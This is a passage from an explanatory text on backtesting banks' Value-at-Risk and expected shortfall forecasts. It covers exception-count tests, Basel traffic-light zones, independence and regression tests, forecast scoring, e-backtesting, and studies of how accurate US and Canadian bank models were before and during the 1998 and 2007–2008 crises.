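Suppose a supervisor wants to limit false alarms to 5% and to have an 80% chance of detecting a model with 98% coverage. Over n days, a correct model produces 0.01n exceptions on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.0099n). The faulty model produces 0.02n, with a standard deviation of √(0.0196n). If both counts are roughly normal, the cutoff has to lie 1.645 standard deviations above the correct model's average to meet the first condition, and 0.842 standard deviations below the faulty model's average to meet the second. Both hold when

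0.01n + 1.645 × √(0.0099n) = 0.02n − 0.842 × √(0.0196n).

Dividing by √n and rearranging gives

√n = (1.645 × 0.0995 + 0.842 × 0.14) / 0.01 ≈ 28.2,

so n is about 800 days, or a little more than three years. The exact binomial calculation gives a slightly higher answer, because the cutoff has to be a whole number. With 850 days and a cutoff of fourteen exceptions, the false-alarm rate is about 5% and the power about 80%.

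With one year of data, a supervisor who wants no more than 5% false alarms has to set the threshold at six exceptions, and then detects the 98% model just 38% of the time. A larger fault takes much less data to detect. The same formula gives about 240 days for a model with 97% coverage, so the one-year test works reasonably well when exceptions are three times as frequent as they should be.

The difficulty comes from the small number of exceptions. In 800 days, a correct model is expected to produce eight exceptions and the 98% model sixteen, and a supervisor needs counts of about that size to tell the two models apart. Testing for rarer events takes proportionally longer. The Basel Committee recognised that the 99th percentile is harder to estimate reliably than a less extreme one, but it wanted the test to use the same confidence level as the capital requirement.

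Even doubling the window to 500 days would help only moderately. If the amber zone started at nine exceptions, the false-alarm rate would fall from 10.8% to 6.7%, and the chance that a model with only 98% coverage stays green would fall from 43.9% to 33%.

A longer window makes the test better at finding a fault that has been there all along, but worse at finding a new one, because it mixes old forecasts with new ones. Suppose a bank's model has 99% coverage for two years, and then the bank starts trading a new product that the model handles badly, so coverage drops to 97%. A year later, a three-year count contains an average of 12.5 exceptions, against 7.5 for a model that had stayed correct. If the supervisor limits false alarms to 5%, the three-year count detects the problem 48% of the time, while a one-year count, which contains only forecasts made since the change, detects it 76% of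 the time.

Banks change their trading positions daily and revise their models often, so a three-year count may combine the records of several models. The bank could instead run today's model on the past three years of prices, but that is weaker evidence than a record of forecasts made in advance, because the model's developers have already seen those prices and may have adjusted the model to fit them.

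### The size and timing of losses

Like the zones, Kupiec's statistic ignores how far a loss exceeds VaR. One advantage is that a supervisor can test the count without knowing the distribution of profits and losses, because, as Campbell notes, a correct VaR produces exceptions at the right rate whatever that distribution is. A test of loss size generally needs an assumption about the distribution.

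The timing of exceptions within the year doesn't affect the count either. Campbell suggests that four exceptions on consecutive days may be a stronger sign of poor risk management than eight spread evenly over time. A bank can find it harder to recover from a run of large losses than from more losses spread further apart. But the multiplier rises after eight exceptions in a year and not after four.

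A run of exceptions is also evidence that the model is wrong. If a large loss today makes another more likely tomorrow, a correct model raises tomorrow's VaR enough to keep the chance of an exception at 1%. Exceptions are therefore independent when the VaR is right every day, however turbulent the market. The false-alarm rate of 10.8% relies on this independence, so it is reliable. The other rows of the Committee's table rely on the much less realistic assumption that a faulty model is equally wrong every day. A model that reacts slowly to the market, for example, sets VaR too high in quiet periods and too low in turbulent ones.

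A simple example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a bank's VaR is too high in nine years out of ten, so that losses exceed it on only 0.5% of days. In the tenth year markets are turbulent, and losses exceed it on 5.5% of days. The long-run average is exactly 1%, as it should be. This table compares the bank's results, averaged over both kinds of year, with those of a model that is correct every day:

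| | Correct every day | Correct only on average |
|---|---|---|
| Average exceptions a year | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Standard deviation of the yearly count | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| Chance of leaving the green zone | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| Chance of reaching the red zone | 0.025% | 8.9% |

The two models leave the green zone equally often, but the slow model reaches the red zone about once in 11 years and the correct one about once in 4,000 years. In a quiet year, the slow model has a 99% chance of staying green, so a green result from such a year is almost no evidence of how the model will perform in a turbulent one. In a turbulent year, it has an 88% chance of reaching the red zone, but by then the bank has taken the losses.

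Lopez points out that Kupiec's test also has no power to detect clustering in a model whose average exception rate is correct. Credit-risk modellers face a similar problem, because borrowers tend to default together in a recession. Tasche (2003), in *A traffic lights approach to PD validation*, concluded that the ordinary binomial test is therefore unsuitable for checking forecasts of default rates, and derived cutoffs that allow for correlation. Using such cutoffs for VaR would be awkward, since a cutoff that tolerates clusters would also pass models that react slowly.

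A method can have the right average exception rate and still forecast poorly. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, compared three sets of daily 99% VaR forecasts for a future on the S&P share index from 2008 to the start of 2022. Historical simulation over 250 days had the worst accuracy score but was the only method to pass a standard test of calibration, meaning agreement between forecasts and outcomes. The method with the best score, which estimated volatility from price movements within the day, failed the test.

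Dimitriadis and Puke used a regression test rather than an exception count. But the traffic-light approach also checks calibration, and they warn that it could lead supervisors to accept a slow model and reject a more informative one. The rejected forecasts did have a fault, so failing them was correct. But a bank can often fix such a fault by rescaling its VaR, while rescaling can't make a slow model respond when risk rises from one day to the next.

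### Is a limited rule better than judgement alone?

The Basel Committee knew about most of these weaknesses in 1996 but preferred an imperfect rule to a "purely judgmental standard" or no incentives at all.

A supervisor would often be unsure in any one year whether a model was faulty, but the rule looks better as a way of setting capital. If the supervisor applied the 1996 additions every time, a correct model would have an average multiplier of 3.05, so false alarms would raise the bank's capital by only 1.7%. A model with 97% coverage would have an average multiplier of 3.63. With normally distributed P&L, it would need 3.71 to make up for its low VaR, so over many years the bank would hold about 98% of the right amount.

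This result depends on favourable assumptions. With the fat-tailed distribution in Campbell's example, the 97% model needs a multiplier of about 4.2, and the bank's capital would be about an eighth too low. The average also leaves out timing, because the additions to a slow model's multiplier come after the losses that the capital was meant to absorb.

If supervisors relied on judgement alone, nobody would know their error rate. They would also have to argue with each bank about a model that the bank understands better than they do, and the bank could dispute any increase in capital as arbitrary. A published table gives them a starting point that doesn't depend on how persuasive the bank is. The Committee's case for using a rule is therefore convincing, but its case for this particular rule is weaker, because supervisors could also have required a two-year count alongside the one-year count,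 or backtests at less extreme percentiles, which the Committee left as options for banks.

Judgement is most useful in the amber zone, where the count is least conclusive. In the example with 1,000 banks, a supervisor who applied every addition automatically would raise capital requirements for 97 banks with correct models and 65 with faulty ones.

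## Which tests are stronger than counting, and what do they need?

A supervisor who only counts exceptions ignores most of a bank's trading record. The dates of the exceptions, the market conditions on the evening before and the size of the losses are also evidence about the model. Statisticians have built tests that use this evidence, but they need more than a count does, such as a longer record, a more detailed forecast or an assumption about how losses behave.

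### Exceptions that follow one another

In 1998 the econometrician Peter Christoffersen devised a test of whether exceptions are independent, as they should be when VaR is right every day. The tester looks at each pair of successive days and counts four kinds of transition: from an ordinary day to another ordinary day (n00), from an ordinary day to an exception (n01), from an exception to an ordinary day (n10), and from one exception to another (n11). The exception rates after an ordinary day, after an exception and overall are then

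π01 = n01/(n00 + n01), π11 = n11/(n10 + n11), π = (n01 + n11)/(n00 + n01 + n10 + n11).

If exceptions are independent, π01 and π11 differ only by chance. The independence statistic compares how well two separate rates and a single rate fit the data:

LR(independence) = 2 × ln{ [(1 − π01)^n00 × π01^n01 × (1 − π11)^n10 × π11^n11] / [(1 − π)^(n00 + n10) × π^(n01 + n11)] }.

As with Kupiec's test, an independence statistic above 3.84 rejects the model at the 5% level. This statistic does not measure whether the overall exception rate is right, so Christoffersen added Kupiec's statistic to it. The sum tests "conditional coverage", meaning that exceptions occur at the right rate and independently of one another. Its 5% cutoff is 5.99.

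Campbell's comparison of four exceptions in a row with eight spread evenly over a year shows how the tests differ. A run of four contains one transition into the run, three within it and one out of it:

| 250 days | Four exceptions in a row | Eight spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| n00, n01, n10, n11 | 244, 1, 1, 3 | 233, 8, 8, 0 |
| Independence statistic (cutoff 3.84) | 23.5 | 0.5 |
| Kupiec's statistic (cutoff 3.84) | 0.8 | 7.7 |
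| Conditional coverage statistic (cutoff 5.99) | 24.3 | 8.3 |
| Basel zone | Green | Amber |

The bank with four exceptions in a row stays in the green zone and passes Kupiec's test, but the independence test overwhelmingly rejects its model. Even one pair of exceptions on successive days is strong evidence against a model, because a correct model produces such a pair in only about 2.4% of years. If a year has two exceptions and they fall on successive days, the independence statistic is 7.5.

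The test looks back only one day, however. If a bank's only three exceptions in a year fall on the Monday, Wednesday and Friday of the same week, the statistic is only 0.07. The test also has trouble detecting slow clustering. Consider the earlier model that is correct only on average, with exceptions on 0.5% of days in nine years and 5.5% in the turbulent tenth. Over the ten years it produces about 25 exceptions but only 0.8 back-to-back pairs on average, compared with 0.25 for a correct model. With 25 exceptions, the test rejects a model only if there are at least two pairs, so this one would usually pass.

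### Exceptions that someone could have predicted

A regression can use more than yesterday's result. The tester gives each day a "hit" value of 0.99 if it was an exception and −0.01 if it wasn't, so that a correct 99% VaR has an average hit of zero. The tester then fits

hit = a + b1 × x1 + b2 × x2 + … + error,

where each x is something the bank knew the evening before. If VaR was right every day, nothing known in advance can predict the hits, and a and all the b's should be zero apart from chance. Robert Engle and Simone Manganelli proposed a test of this kind in 2004, using past hits and the VaR forecast itself as predictors.

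Dimitriadis and Puke classify VaR backtests by the information they condition on. Kupiec's test conditions on none, Christoffersen's on whether yesterday was an exception, and a regression can use any recorded data. Extra information can make a test much stronger. Suppose the tester of the slow model has a measure of recent volatility that separates the turbulent year from the other nine. A likelihood-ratio test comparing the exception rates, 5.5% in the turbulent year and 0.5% in the others, then gives a statistic of about 32. The model would usually pass Christoffersen's test on the same record.

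But the tester has to choose the right predictor. Trying many until one looks significant produces false alarms. With two or three exceptions a year, a regression with several predictors mostly fits noise. These tests also rely on large-sample approximations, so they suit a record of many years better than an annual review.

### Scoring forecasts

Another approach gives each forecast a penalty score and compares the averages. For a 99% VaR, the usual score adds 0.99 for every dollar by which the loss exceeds the forecast, and 0.01 for every dollar by which the loss falls below it. Raising the forecast slightly lowers the score by 0.99 per dollar on days when the loss is larger than the forecast and raises it by 0.01 per dollar on days when the loss is smaller. These effects balance when the loss is larger on exactly 1% of days, so the true 99% VaR has the lowest expected score.

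Statisticians call a quantity "elicitable" if there is a scoring function whose expected value is lowest only at the quantity's true value. The mean is elicitable because squared error is such a function. If a quantity is elicitable, a supervisor can rank forecasters of it without knowing the true distribution of losses.

Dimitriadis and Puke split the average score into three parts:

score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

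To measure miscalibration, they correct the forecasts with a regression of outcomes on forecasts and see how much the score improves. Discrimination is how far the corrected forecasts beat a single constant forecast, so it measures the ability to tell risky days from quiet ones. Uncertainty is the score of the constant forecast, which is the same for every method. These are the results for the three sets of S&P forecasts described earlier, where a lower score is better:

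| Method | Score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Calibration test p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility estimated from movements within the day | 4.018 | 0.270 | 1.831 | 0.003 |
| GARCH (volatility estimated from past daily returns) | 4.089 | 0.148 | 1.638 | 0.006 |
| Historical simulation over 250 days | 5.114 | 0.077 | 0.543 | 0.321 |

The uncertainty term is 5.579. A low p-value means the calibration test rejected the method. Even a perfect correction would lower historical simulation's score only to about 5.04, because the method discriminates poorly. The other two methods score far better than that without correction.

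Dimitriadis and Puke also provide significance tests for differences in each component. The tests assume that the statistical behaviour of forecasts and outcomes is stable over time. They are also hard for a supervisor to use, because they need at least two sets of forecasts for the same portfolio and a bank normally submits one.

### Why expected shortfall has no score of its own

In 2011 the statistician Tilmann Gneiting showed that expected shortfall (ES) is not elicitable. Two portfolios with the same 97.5% ES help show why. Portfolio A always loses exactly $2 million, so its ES is $2 million. Portfolio B loses $4 million with probability 1.25% and otherwise loses nothing. Half of its worst 2.5% of cases are losses of $4 million and half are zero, so its ES is also $2 million.

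Now toss a coin each day to decide which portfolio to hold. A loss of $4 million has probability 0.625%, and the remaining 1.875% of the worst cases are losses of $2 million, so the ES is

(0.625 × 4 + 1.875 × 2)/2.5 = $2.5 million.

If a suitable score for ES existed, a forecast of $2 million would have the lowest expected score under both A and B. The expected score under the coin toss is the average of the expected scores under A and B, so $2 million would have the lowest expected score there too. But the ES under the coin toss is $2.5 million, so no such score can exist.

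A and B have different 97.5% VaRs, $2 million and zero, and this suggests a way out. Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel proved in 2016 that VaR and ES are elicitable as a pair. A formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev connects them:

ES = the minimum over z of { z + E[(L − z)+]/(1 − p) },

where p is the confidence level, (L − z)+ is the amount by which the loss exceeds z, or zero if it doesn't, and the minimum occurs when z is the VaR. Once VaR is known, finding ES is therefore a matter of estimating an average, and averages are easy to score.

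Checking one bank's ES forecast requires only a statistic that behaves differently when the forecast is too low. Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely published three tests of this kind in 2014. Ranking rival forecasts is a separate task that requires a score. Much of the disagreement over whether ES can be backtested comes from treating the two tasks as one. Some people concluded from Gneiting's result that it could not be, and Spring (2021), who implemented five tests in *Backtesting the Expected Shortfall*, still described the discussion as ongoing.

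The sceptics are still partly right, because these tests don't examine ES alone. Gross, Kruger and Toerien (2025) report in *Extending the Application of Dynamic Bayesian Networks in Calculating Market Risk* that He, Kou and Peng call the Acerbi–Székely tests "indirect", a label for tests that examine the loss distribution or several risk measures together. ES can be tested, but only with a VaR forecast, a forecast of the whole tail or a model of how losses behave.

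### Adding up the tail losses

One of Acerbi and Székely's tests adds up the losses on exception days, each divided by the ES forecast for that day. Over T days at the 97.5% level,

Z = [1/(0.025 × T)] × the sum of L/ES over the days when L exceeds VaR.

(They subtract this from 1, which only changes the sign and starting point.) If the VaR and ES forecasts are right, Z has an expected value of 1. It rises if there are too many exceptions or the losses on those days are too large.

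Suppose a bank reports a 97.5% VaR of $1.7 million and an ES of $2.0 million, and has seven exceptions in 250 days, against an expected 6.25. If those seven losses average $2.0 million, Z is 7/6.25, or 1.12. If they average $3.2 million, Z is 1.79. Acerbi and Székely found that a cutoff of about 1.7 gives roughly 5% false alarms over 250 days for a wide range of loss distributions, so the test would reject the second record but not the first, while a test that only counts exceptions would treat them alike.

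The cutoff assumes that losses on different days are independent. Gross and colleagues point out that the tester has to check separately whether exceptions are independent. The tester must also fix the number of days in advance.

Du and Escanciano (2017), in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall*, weight each exception by how far into the forecast tail it falls. At the 97.5% level, an exception has a weight of 0.2 if the bank's model put the chance of a larger loss at 2%, and 0.96 if it put that chance at 0.1%. With a correct model, the weights of the exceptions average 0.5. The test requires the bank to forecast the whole tail, and because no weight can exceed 1, it can't distinguish a very large loss from a catastrophic one.

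Gross and colleagues applied both kinds of test, among others, to 7,286 forecasts of ten-day 97.5% ES for the S&P 500 between 1991 and 2020. None of their thirteen models produced statistically accurate forecasts. But successive ten-day periods overlap by nine days, so large losses would cluster even if a model were right, which makes the rejections harder to interpret.

### Betting against the bank's forecast

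In *E-backtesting*, Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2025) treat a backtest as a series of bets. The tester starts with $1 of imaginary money and each day stakes part of it on a bet that pays off when the bank's forecast is too low. If the forecasts are adequate, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the tester's money is not expected to grow. A large gain is therefore evidence against the bank's forecasts.

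The payoff from each dollar staked is an e-value, which Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, define as a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most one if the hypothesis is true. For a 99% VaR, a suitable bet pays $100 on an exception and nothing otherwise. For ES at level p, the payoff is

e = (L − VaR)+ / [(1 − p) × (ES − VaR)].

The payoff is the actual loss beyond VaR divided by the average implied by the bank's VaR and expected shortfall (ES) forecasts, where days without a loss beyond VaR count as zero. If the VaR forecast is right and the ES forecast is not too low, the expected payoff is at most one.

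The tester stakes a fraction λ of the current wealth M and keeps the rest, so that

M(today) = M(yesterday) × (1 − λ + λ × e).

This running wealth is an e-process. The tester may change λ every day, provided the choice comes before the day's loss is known.

The bank with a VaR of $1.7 million and an ES of $2.0 million implies an average of 0.025 × 0.3 = $0.0075 million. A loss of $2.0 million therefore pays 0.3/0.0075 = 40 for each dollar staked, and a loss of $2.6 million pays 120. If the tester always stakes 1%, a day with no loss beyond VaR multiplies wealth by 0.99, while a loss of $2.6 million multiplies it by 0.99 + 1.2 = 2.19. Here is a record of 45 days, with invented losses:

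| Days | Loss | Payoff per dollar staked | Wealth at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | Below VaR | 0 | 0.83 |
| 20 | $2.6 million | 120 | 1.81 |
| 21–39 | Below VaR | 0 | 1.49 |
| 40 | $2.9 million | 160 | 3.87 |
| 41–44 | Below VaR | 0 | 3.72 |
| 45 | $3.2 million | 200 | 11.12 |

If each of the three large losses had been $2.0 million, the final wealth would have been only 1.76. The number of exceptions would have been the same, so most of the evidence comes from the size of the losses.

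Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, gives a wealth threshold for rejecting the forecasts. If the forecasts are adequate, the probability that wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Suppose the tester starts with $1 and plans to stop on reaching $20. No stopping plan can turn fair bets into an expected profit, so expected final wealth is at most $1. It is also at least $20 times the probability of reaching $20, so that probability is at most 1 in 20.

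A supervisor who runs an ordinary 5% test every day on a growing record will eventually reject almost any correct model, because each new check is another chance of a false alarm. Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm across all the checks combined, so the supervisor can check the wealth daily and stop in the middle of a crisis or continue for another year without exceeding that limit.

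Wang and colleagues suggest thresholds of 2, 5 and 10 for minor, substantial and strong evidence, which a regulator could turn into coloured zones. Ville's inequality guarantees only that the false-alarm rates are at most 50%, 20% and 10%, but the actual rates are usually much lower. Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026, *On E-Backtesting*) simulated correct 99% ES forecasts for normally distributed losses over 1,000 days. Wealth passed 3.5 in 3.7% of runs and 9 in 0.7%. They therefore recommend 3.5 as an approximate 5% test, following a rule of thumb from Glenn Shafer. The lower threshold makes the test more sensitive, but the 5% figure rests on simulations with particular distributions instead of a proof that covers all distributions.

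### Choosing the stake

A poor choice of the stake λ can't cause excess false alarms, but it can weaken the test. If the stake is too large, the bets lose most of the money on ordinary days before a big loss arrives, and if it is too small, wealth hardly grows. Wang and colleagues choose the stake that would have made wealth grow fastest on past data. One version uses the past payoffs, another applies today's forecast to past losses, and the default they recommend splits the starting dollar between the two.

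Setting the stake from all past data weakens the test when a model fails only from time to time. Oestmann and Dickhaus simulated a bank that assumed constant volatility while the true volatility rose and fell in a 500-day cycle. Over 1,000 days, the default method reached a wealth of 9 in only 10% of runs. When they used only the most recent 50 days to set the stake, it reached that level in 38% of runs.

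In the magazine *ERCIM News*, Ruodu Wang describes a trial on daily returns of the NASDAQ Composite share index from 2005 to 2021. The test decisively rejected forecasts of 97.5% ES based on past returns or the normal distribution within months of the 2007–2008 crisis. Evidence also built up against fat-tailed forecasts, but more slowly. The test never rejected a forecast set 10% above that of the best fat-tailed model.

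### Reporting more risk makes the test easier to pass

A higher reported ES always lowers the payoff when VaR is held fixed, a property Wang and colleagues call monotonicity. If the bank in the example reported an ES of $2.3 million instead of $2.0 million, the gap between ES and VaR would double and every payoff would halve. By contrast, Kupiec's test and Du and Escanciano's test can reject a bank for being too cautious, which a supervisor worried about too little capital has no reason to do.

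Raising VaR alone doesn't have the same effect. If the bank reports a VaR of $1.9 million and leaves ES at $2.0 million, it implies that losses beyond VaR are very small on average. The payoff on a loss of $2.6 million then rises from 120 to 280. The bank is safe if it overstates both VaR and the gap between VaR and ES. Raising both VaR and ES by 10% does this and reduces the payoff on the same loss to about 88.

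### How many days the bet needs

Oestmann and Dickhaus simulated how long e-backtesting takes to detect a bank that understates VaR and ES by the same percentage. The table gives the number of trading days needed for an 80% chance of reaching a wealth of 3.5. The fat-tailed losses follow a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom:

| Understatement | Normal losses, 95% ES | Normal losses, 99% ES | Fat-tailed losses, 95% ES | Fat-tailed losses, 99% ES |
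|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33 | 46 | 50 | 100 |
| 30% | 92 | 147 | 175 | 465 |
| 20% | 197 | 384 | 491 | 1,371 |
| 10% | 974 | 1,708 | 2,446 | More than 6,000 |

Basel's 97.5% level lies between the two levels tested. For normally distributed losses, the number of days needed to detect an understatement grows roughly with the inverse square of its size, so halving the understatement requires four times as many days, or slightly more.

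The bet detects an understated VaR more slowly than a simple count does. With normal losses, a 99% VaR that is 20% too low produces exceptions on about 3.1% of days. By the earlier sample-size formula, a count with 5% false alarms has an 80% chance of detecting this in about 210 days, compared with 384 for the bet. For a VaR that is 10% too low, the figures are about 1,150 and 1,708 days. The bet takes longer because it lets the supervisor read the result at any time and assumes so little about losses.

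The bet has a clear advantage over counting when VaR is right and only the losses beyond it are larger than the model predicts, because a count has no power to detect that error, however long the record. But the bet is slow here too. Oestmann and Dickhaus find that if a bank reports half the true gap between VaR and ES at the 99% level, detection takes 3,670 days (about 15 years) with normal losses and 4,406 days (about 18 years) with fat-tailed ones. Such a bank understates ES by only about 6% in the normal case and 12% in the fat-tailed one.

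They also worked out the most favourable case for the tester, in which all losses beyond VaR are the same size. If the bank reports half the true gap and the tester chooses the best stake, each exception doubles the tester's wealth. At the 99% level, the tester then loses about 39% of that wealth over the roughly 100 ordinary days between exceptions, which leaves an average gain of about 21% per exception. An 80% chance of reaching a wealth of 3.5 takes 216 days at the 95% level, 1,137 at 99% and 12,139 at 99.9%. The test needs about 11 or 12 expected exceptions at each level, so it takes longer at higher levels because exceptions are rarer.

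Oestmann and Dickhaus prove that, for any fixed record length, some loss distribution has a much higher expected shortfall (ES) than the bank reports but almost never produces the losses that would show it. For example, adding a $500 million loss with a daily probability of one in 10,000 would double an ES of $2.0 million, but a record of 1,000 days has a 90% chance of containing no such loss.

### When the VaR forecast is wrong or missing

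Wang and colleagues make no assumption about the distribution of losses or how they depend on the past, but they need an accurate or suitably cautious VaR forecast. In Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, ES is a minimum reached at the true VaR, so if the reported ES is exactly right, any other VaR below that ES raises the expected payoff above one. With normal losses and a correct 97.5% ES, the expected payoff is about 1.09 if VaR is 10% too low and 1.22 if it is 10% too high. The tester can then profit from a bank whose ES is correct, and Ville's inequality no longer limits false alarms.

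Reporting a wrong VaR doesn't protect a bank that understates ES, because the expected payoff is above one whatever VaR the bank reports. It may delay detection, though. In one of Oestmann and Dickhaus's simulations with fat-tailed losses, detecting a 10% understatement of 99% ES took 1,173 days with the correct VaR and 1,470 days when the bank reported its 98% VaR instead.

Wang and Yu (2026), in *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models*, try to remove the need for a VaR forecast. A simple option is to bet on losses exceeding the reported ES. ES is at least as high as VaR, so if the reported ES is adequate, losses should exceed it on no more than 2.5% of days. This test is valid without a VaR forecast, but it only counts exceedances, so it misses a bank whose tail losses grow larger without becoming more frequent.

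Wang and Yu's main method runs the ES bet in parallel for many candidate values of the unknown VaR and uses only the lowest resulting wealth. If the true VaR is among the candidates, the lowest wealth can't exceed the wealth from the true VaR, so the limit on false alarms holds again.

It is difficult to make sure that the true VaR is among them, because VaR changes every day and allowing every possible path would leave the tester with almost no evidence. Wang and Yu therefore assume that it follows an AR-GARCH model, in which the expected loss depends on the previous day's loss and volatility depends on recent shocks and past volatility. They don't assume a particular distribution for the shocks, but the model has to describe the true VaR throughout the test, and the bank has to report slightly more ES than the bare minimum. The supervisor then has to rely on a model of the bank's losses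 instead of the bank's VaR forecast, and taking the lowest wealth makes an understated ES harder to detect.

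## What have backtests shown about banks' models in practice?

Banks' VaR forecasts have mostly been too high in calm years and too low in crises. Some large banks have gone years with almost no exceptions and then had ten or more within twelve months. Daily P&L is usually confidential, so the evidence comes from a few small studies and from the exception counts that banks now publish.

### Six American banks and the Russian default

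*How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) was the first detailed study of models in use at banks. It used the daily P&L and one-day 99% VaR of six large US banks, in most cases from January 1998 to March 2000. To hide the banks' identities, Berkowitz and O'Brien divided each bank's figures by the standard deviation of its P&L.

The six banks had 16 exceptions over 3,640 days of data, whereas correct models would have produced about 36. Fourteen of the 16 fell between August and October 1998, when Russia devalued the rouble and defaulted on its debt, and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. The banks had exceptions on 3.6% of days in those three months. In all the other months together they had two exceptions, against an expected 33.

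The researchers compared each bank's model with a GARCH model, which knew nothing about the bank's positions and used only its past P&L. It updates its estimate of volatility every day:

tomorrow's variance = a + b × (today's surprise)² + c × today's variance,

where the surprise is the difference between the day's P&L and the model's prediction. The VaR is then 2.33 standard deviations minus the expected profit. This table gives the results for both:

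| Bank | Exceptions, bank's model | Of these, August to October 1998 | Bank's average VaR ÷ actual 99th-percentile loss | Exceptions, GARCH | Average GARCH VaR ÷ bank's average VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.05 | 6 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 0.77 | 6 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.62 | 13 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 3.28 | 4 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.02 | 12 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 1.78 | 2 | 1.40 |

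GARCH had 43 exceptions, or 1.2% of days, which is close to the target. For five of the six banks, its average VaR was lower than that of the bank's own model, and so required less capital. The total and the largest losses beyond VaR were about the same as for the banks' own models, because GARCH's forecasts rose when higher ones were needed. In the autumn of 1998, its VaR was 80% to 250% higher than in the previous three months at four of the five banks that had exceptions. The banks' own VaRs changed by between −20% and +30%.

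Twenty of GARCH's 43 exceptions also fell in those three months, and formal tests rejected it about as often as they rejected the banks' models. It had an advantage because it was fitted to P&L that included fees, which the banks left out of their VaR. Still, the banks' models should have beaten GARCH but didn't, even though they used detailed data on tens of thousands of positions and GARCH used none.

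The traffic-light test would have detected very little of this. On these counts, only bank 2 could have left the green zone, and it could only have reached amber. Bank 6 would have stayed green, with three exceptions in more than two years, although it lost 14 standard deviations on one day. Under a normal distribution, the chance of a loss even one standard deviation beyond a 99% VaR is 0.04%.

### Why banks reported so much risk

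Canadian banks were more cautious still. For *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, Perignon, Deng and Wang (2008) used software to extract daily VaR and P&L from the annual reports of the six largest. Over a combined 7,354 trading days, the banks had two exceptions, while correct models would have produced about 74. The researchers estimated that the banks overstated their VaR by 19% to 79%.

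This is surprising because a high VaR raises a bank's capital requirement. Part of the explanation is that banks counted fee income in P&L but not in VaR. When Berkowitz and O'Brien subtracted each bank's average P&L from its daily results, the average exception rate rose to about 1%. But the three most cautious banks hardly changed, and the clustering of exceptions in 1998 got worse. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that a large fraction of US and international banks tested their models on P&L that included fees, commissions and intraday trading. Their simulations suggest that this can lead supervisors to accept faulty models and can significantly reduce capital.

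Another cause is that several of the most cautious American banks added up separate VaRs for, say, currencies and interest rates, which ignores diversification between them. The Canadian study also cites underestimated diversification, along with "extreme cautiousness".

Banks may also have reported high VaRs because they feared the test, which penalises too many exceptions but never too few. Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on “How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?”*, lists this asymmetry among the causes. But the multiplier alone can't justify so much caution. With the GARCH forecasts, bank 3 would have had 13 exceptions and perhaps the maximum multiplier of 4, but its VaR would have been only a third as high, so its capital requirement would have fallen by more than half. A bank that chose the higher figure must have cared about something else, such as the supervisor's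 questions after an exception, or not known how inaccurate its model was. Berkowitz and O'Brien favour an explanation like the second for banks 3, 4 and 5, which had less modelling experience and generally less sophisticated models than the others.

### 2007 and 2008

Banks' value-at-risk estimates were no longer conservative in the financial crisis. The consultancy McKinsey writes that many banks reported more than 30 exceptions over 2007 and 2008, when three to five would have been normal.

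O’Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, had better data, because five large US banks gave the Federal Reserve their daily VaR and P&L from the early 2000s until after the main events of the crisis. The researchers date the crisis from June 2007, when the market for mortgage securities began to fail. The last two columns of this table use their figures to compare each bank's average VaR with the loss that it actually exceeded on 1% of days (bank 5's earlier record was too short to include):

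| Bank | Exception rate before the crisis | Exception rate in the crisis | Crisis rate per 250 days | VaR ÷ actual 99th-percentile loss, before | VaR ÷ actual 99th-percentile loss, crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 4.0% | 10 | 1.84 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0 | 10.0% | 25 | 2.27 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.4% | 8 or 9 | 1.80 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0 | 5.1% | 13 | 3.49 | 0.30 |
| 5 | – | 2.7% | 7 | – | 0.53 |

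Before June 2007, four of the five banks set VaR at about twice the right level or more. Afterwards all five set it too low, and at the exception rates in the table, three of them would have been in the red zone. The exception counts understate the problem because they don't measure the size of the losses. Bank 2's largest loss exceeded that day's VaR by about 38 times the bank's average VaR in the crisis, but it counted as one exception.

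The banks' models responded slowly to changes in risk. They estimated VaR from one to five years of market data, about three on average, and the banks typically added new data with a lag of around a month. O'Brien and Szerszen measured the effect by separating quick movements from slow ones in both VaR and the size of daily profits and losses. In the crisis, movements lasting no more than three months made up 80% to 98% of the variation in the size of daily profits and losses, but only 10% to 22% of the variation in VaR. VaR drifted upwards over many months while the risk changed from week to week.

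GARCH again did better than the banks' models. It had fewer exceptions, though still too many, and they did not cluster. But its VaR rose too much after single large losses. At the three banks with the better models, the bank's own VaR usually predicted the size of the next day's profit or loss slightly better than GARCH did, so knowing the positions did help. O'Brien and Szerszen therefore suggest that a bank could calculate what its current positions would have earned on past days and estimate volatility from that series.

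Much of this disappears when the two periods are combined. Over the whole sample, four of the five banks had exception rates that did not differ significantly from 1%, so they would have passed a test like Kupiec's, but tests of independence strongly rejected all five. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng) reports an average of 0.62 exceptions a quarter for 15 large global banks from 2002 to 2012, close to the 0.63 expected from correct models. Combining periods may also explain a result in *Value at Risk Disclosures* (Alkhub, 2011), an unpublished student dissertation that extended the records of two of the Canadian banks to 2010 and found that the banks no longer overstated VaR.

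O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017), in *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*, found that banks' VaR was too high again after the crisis. Tran (2017), in *Value-at-Risk estimates*, reports the same for seven international banks between 2001 and 2012, although some of them also overstated their risk throughout the crisis.

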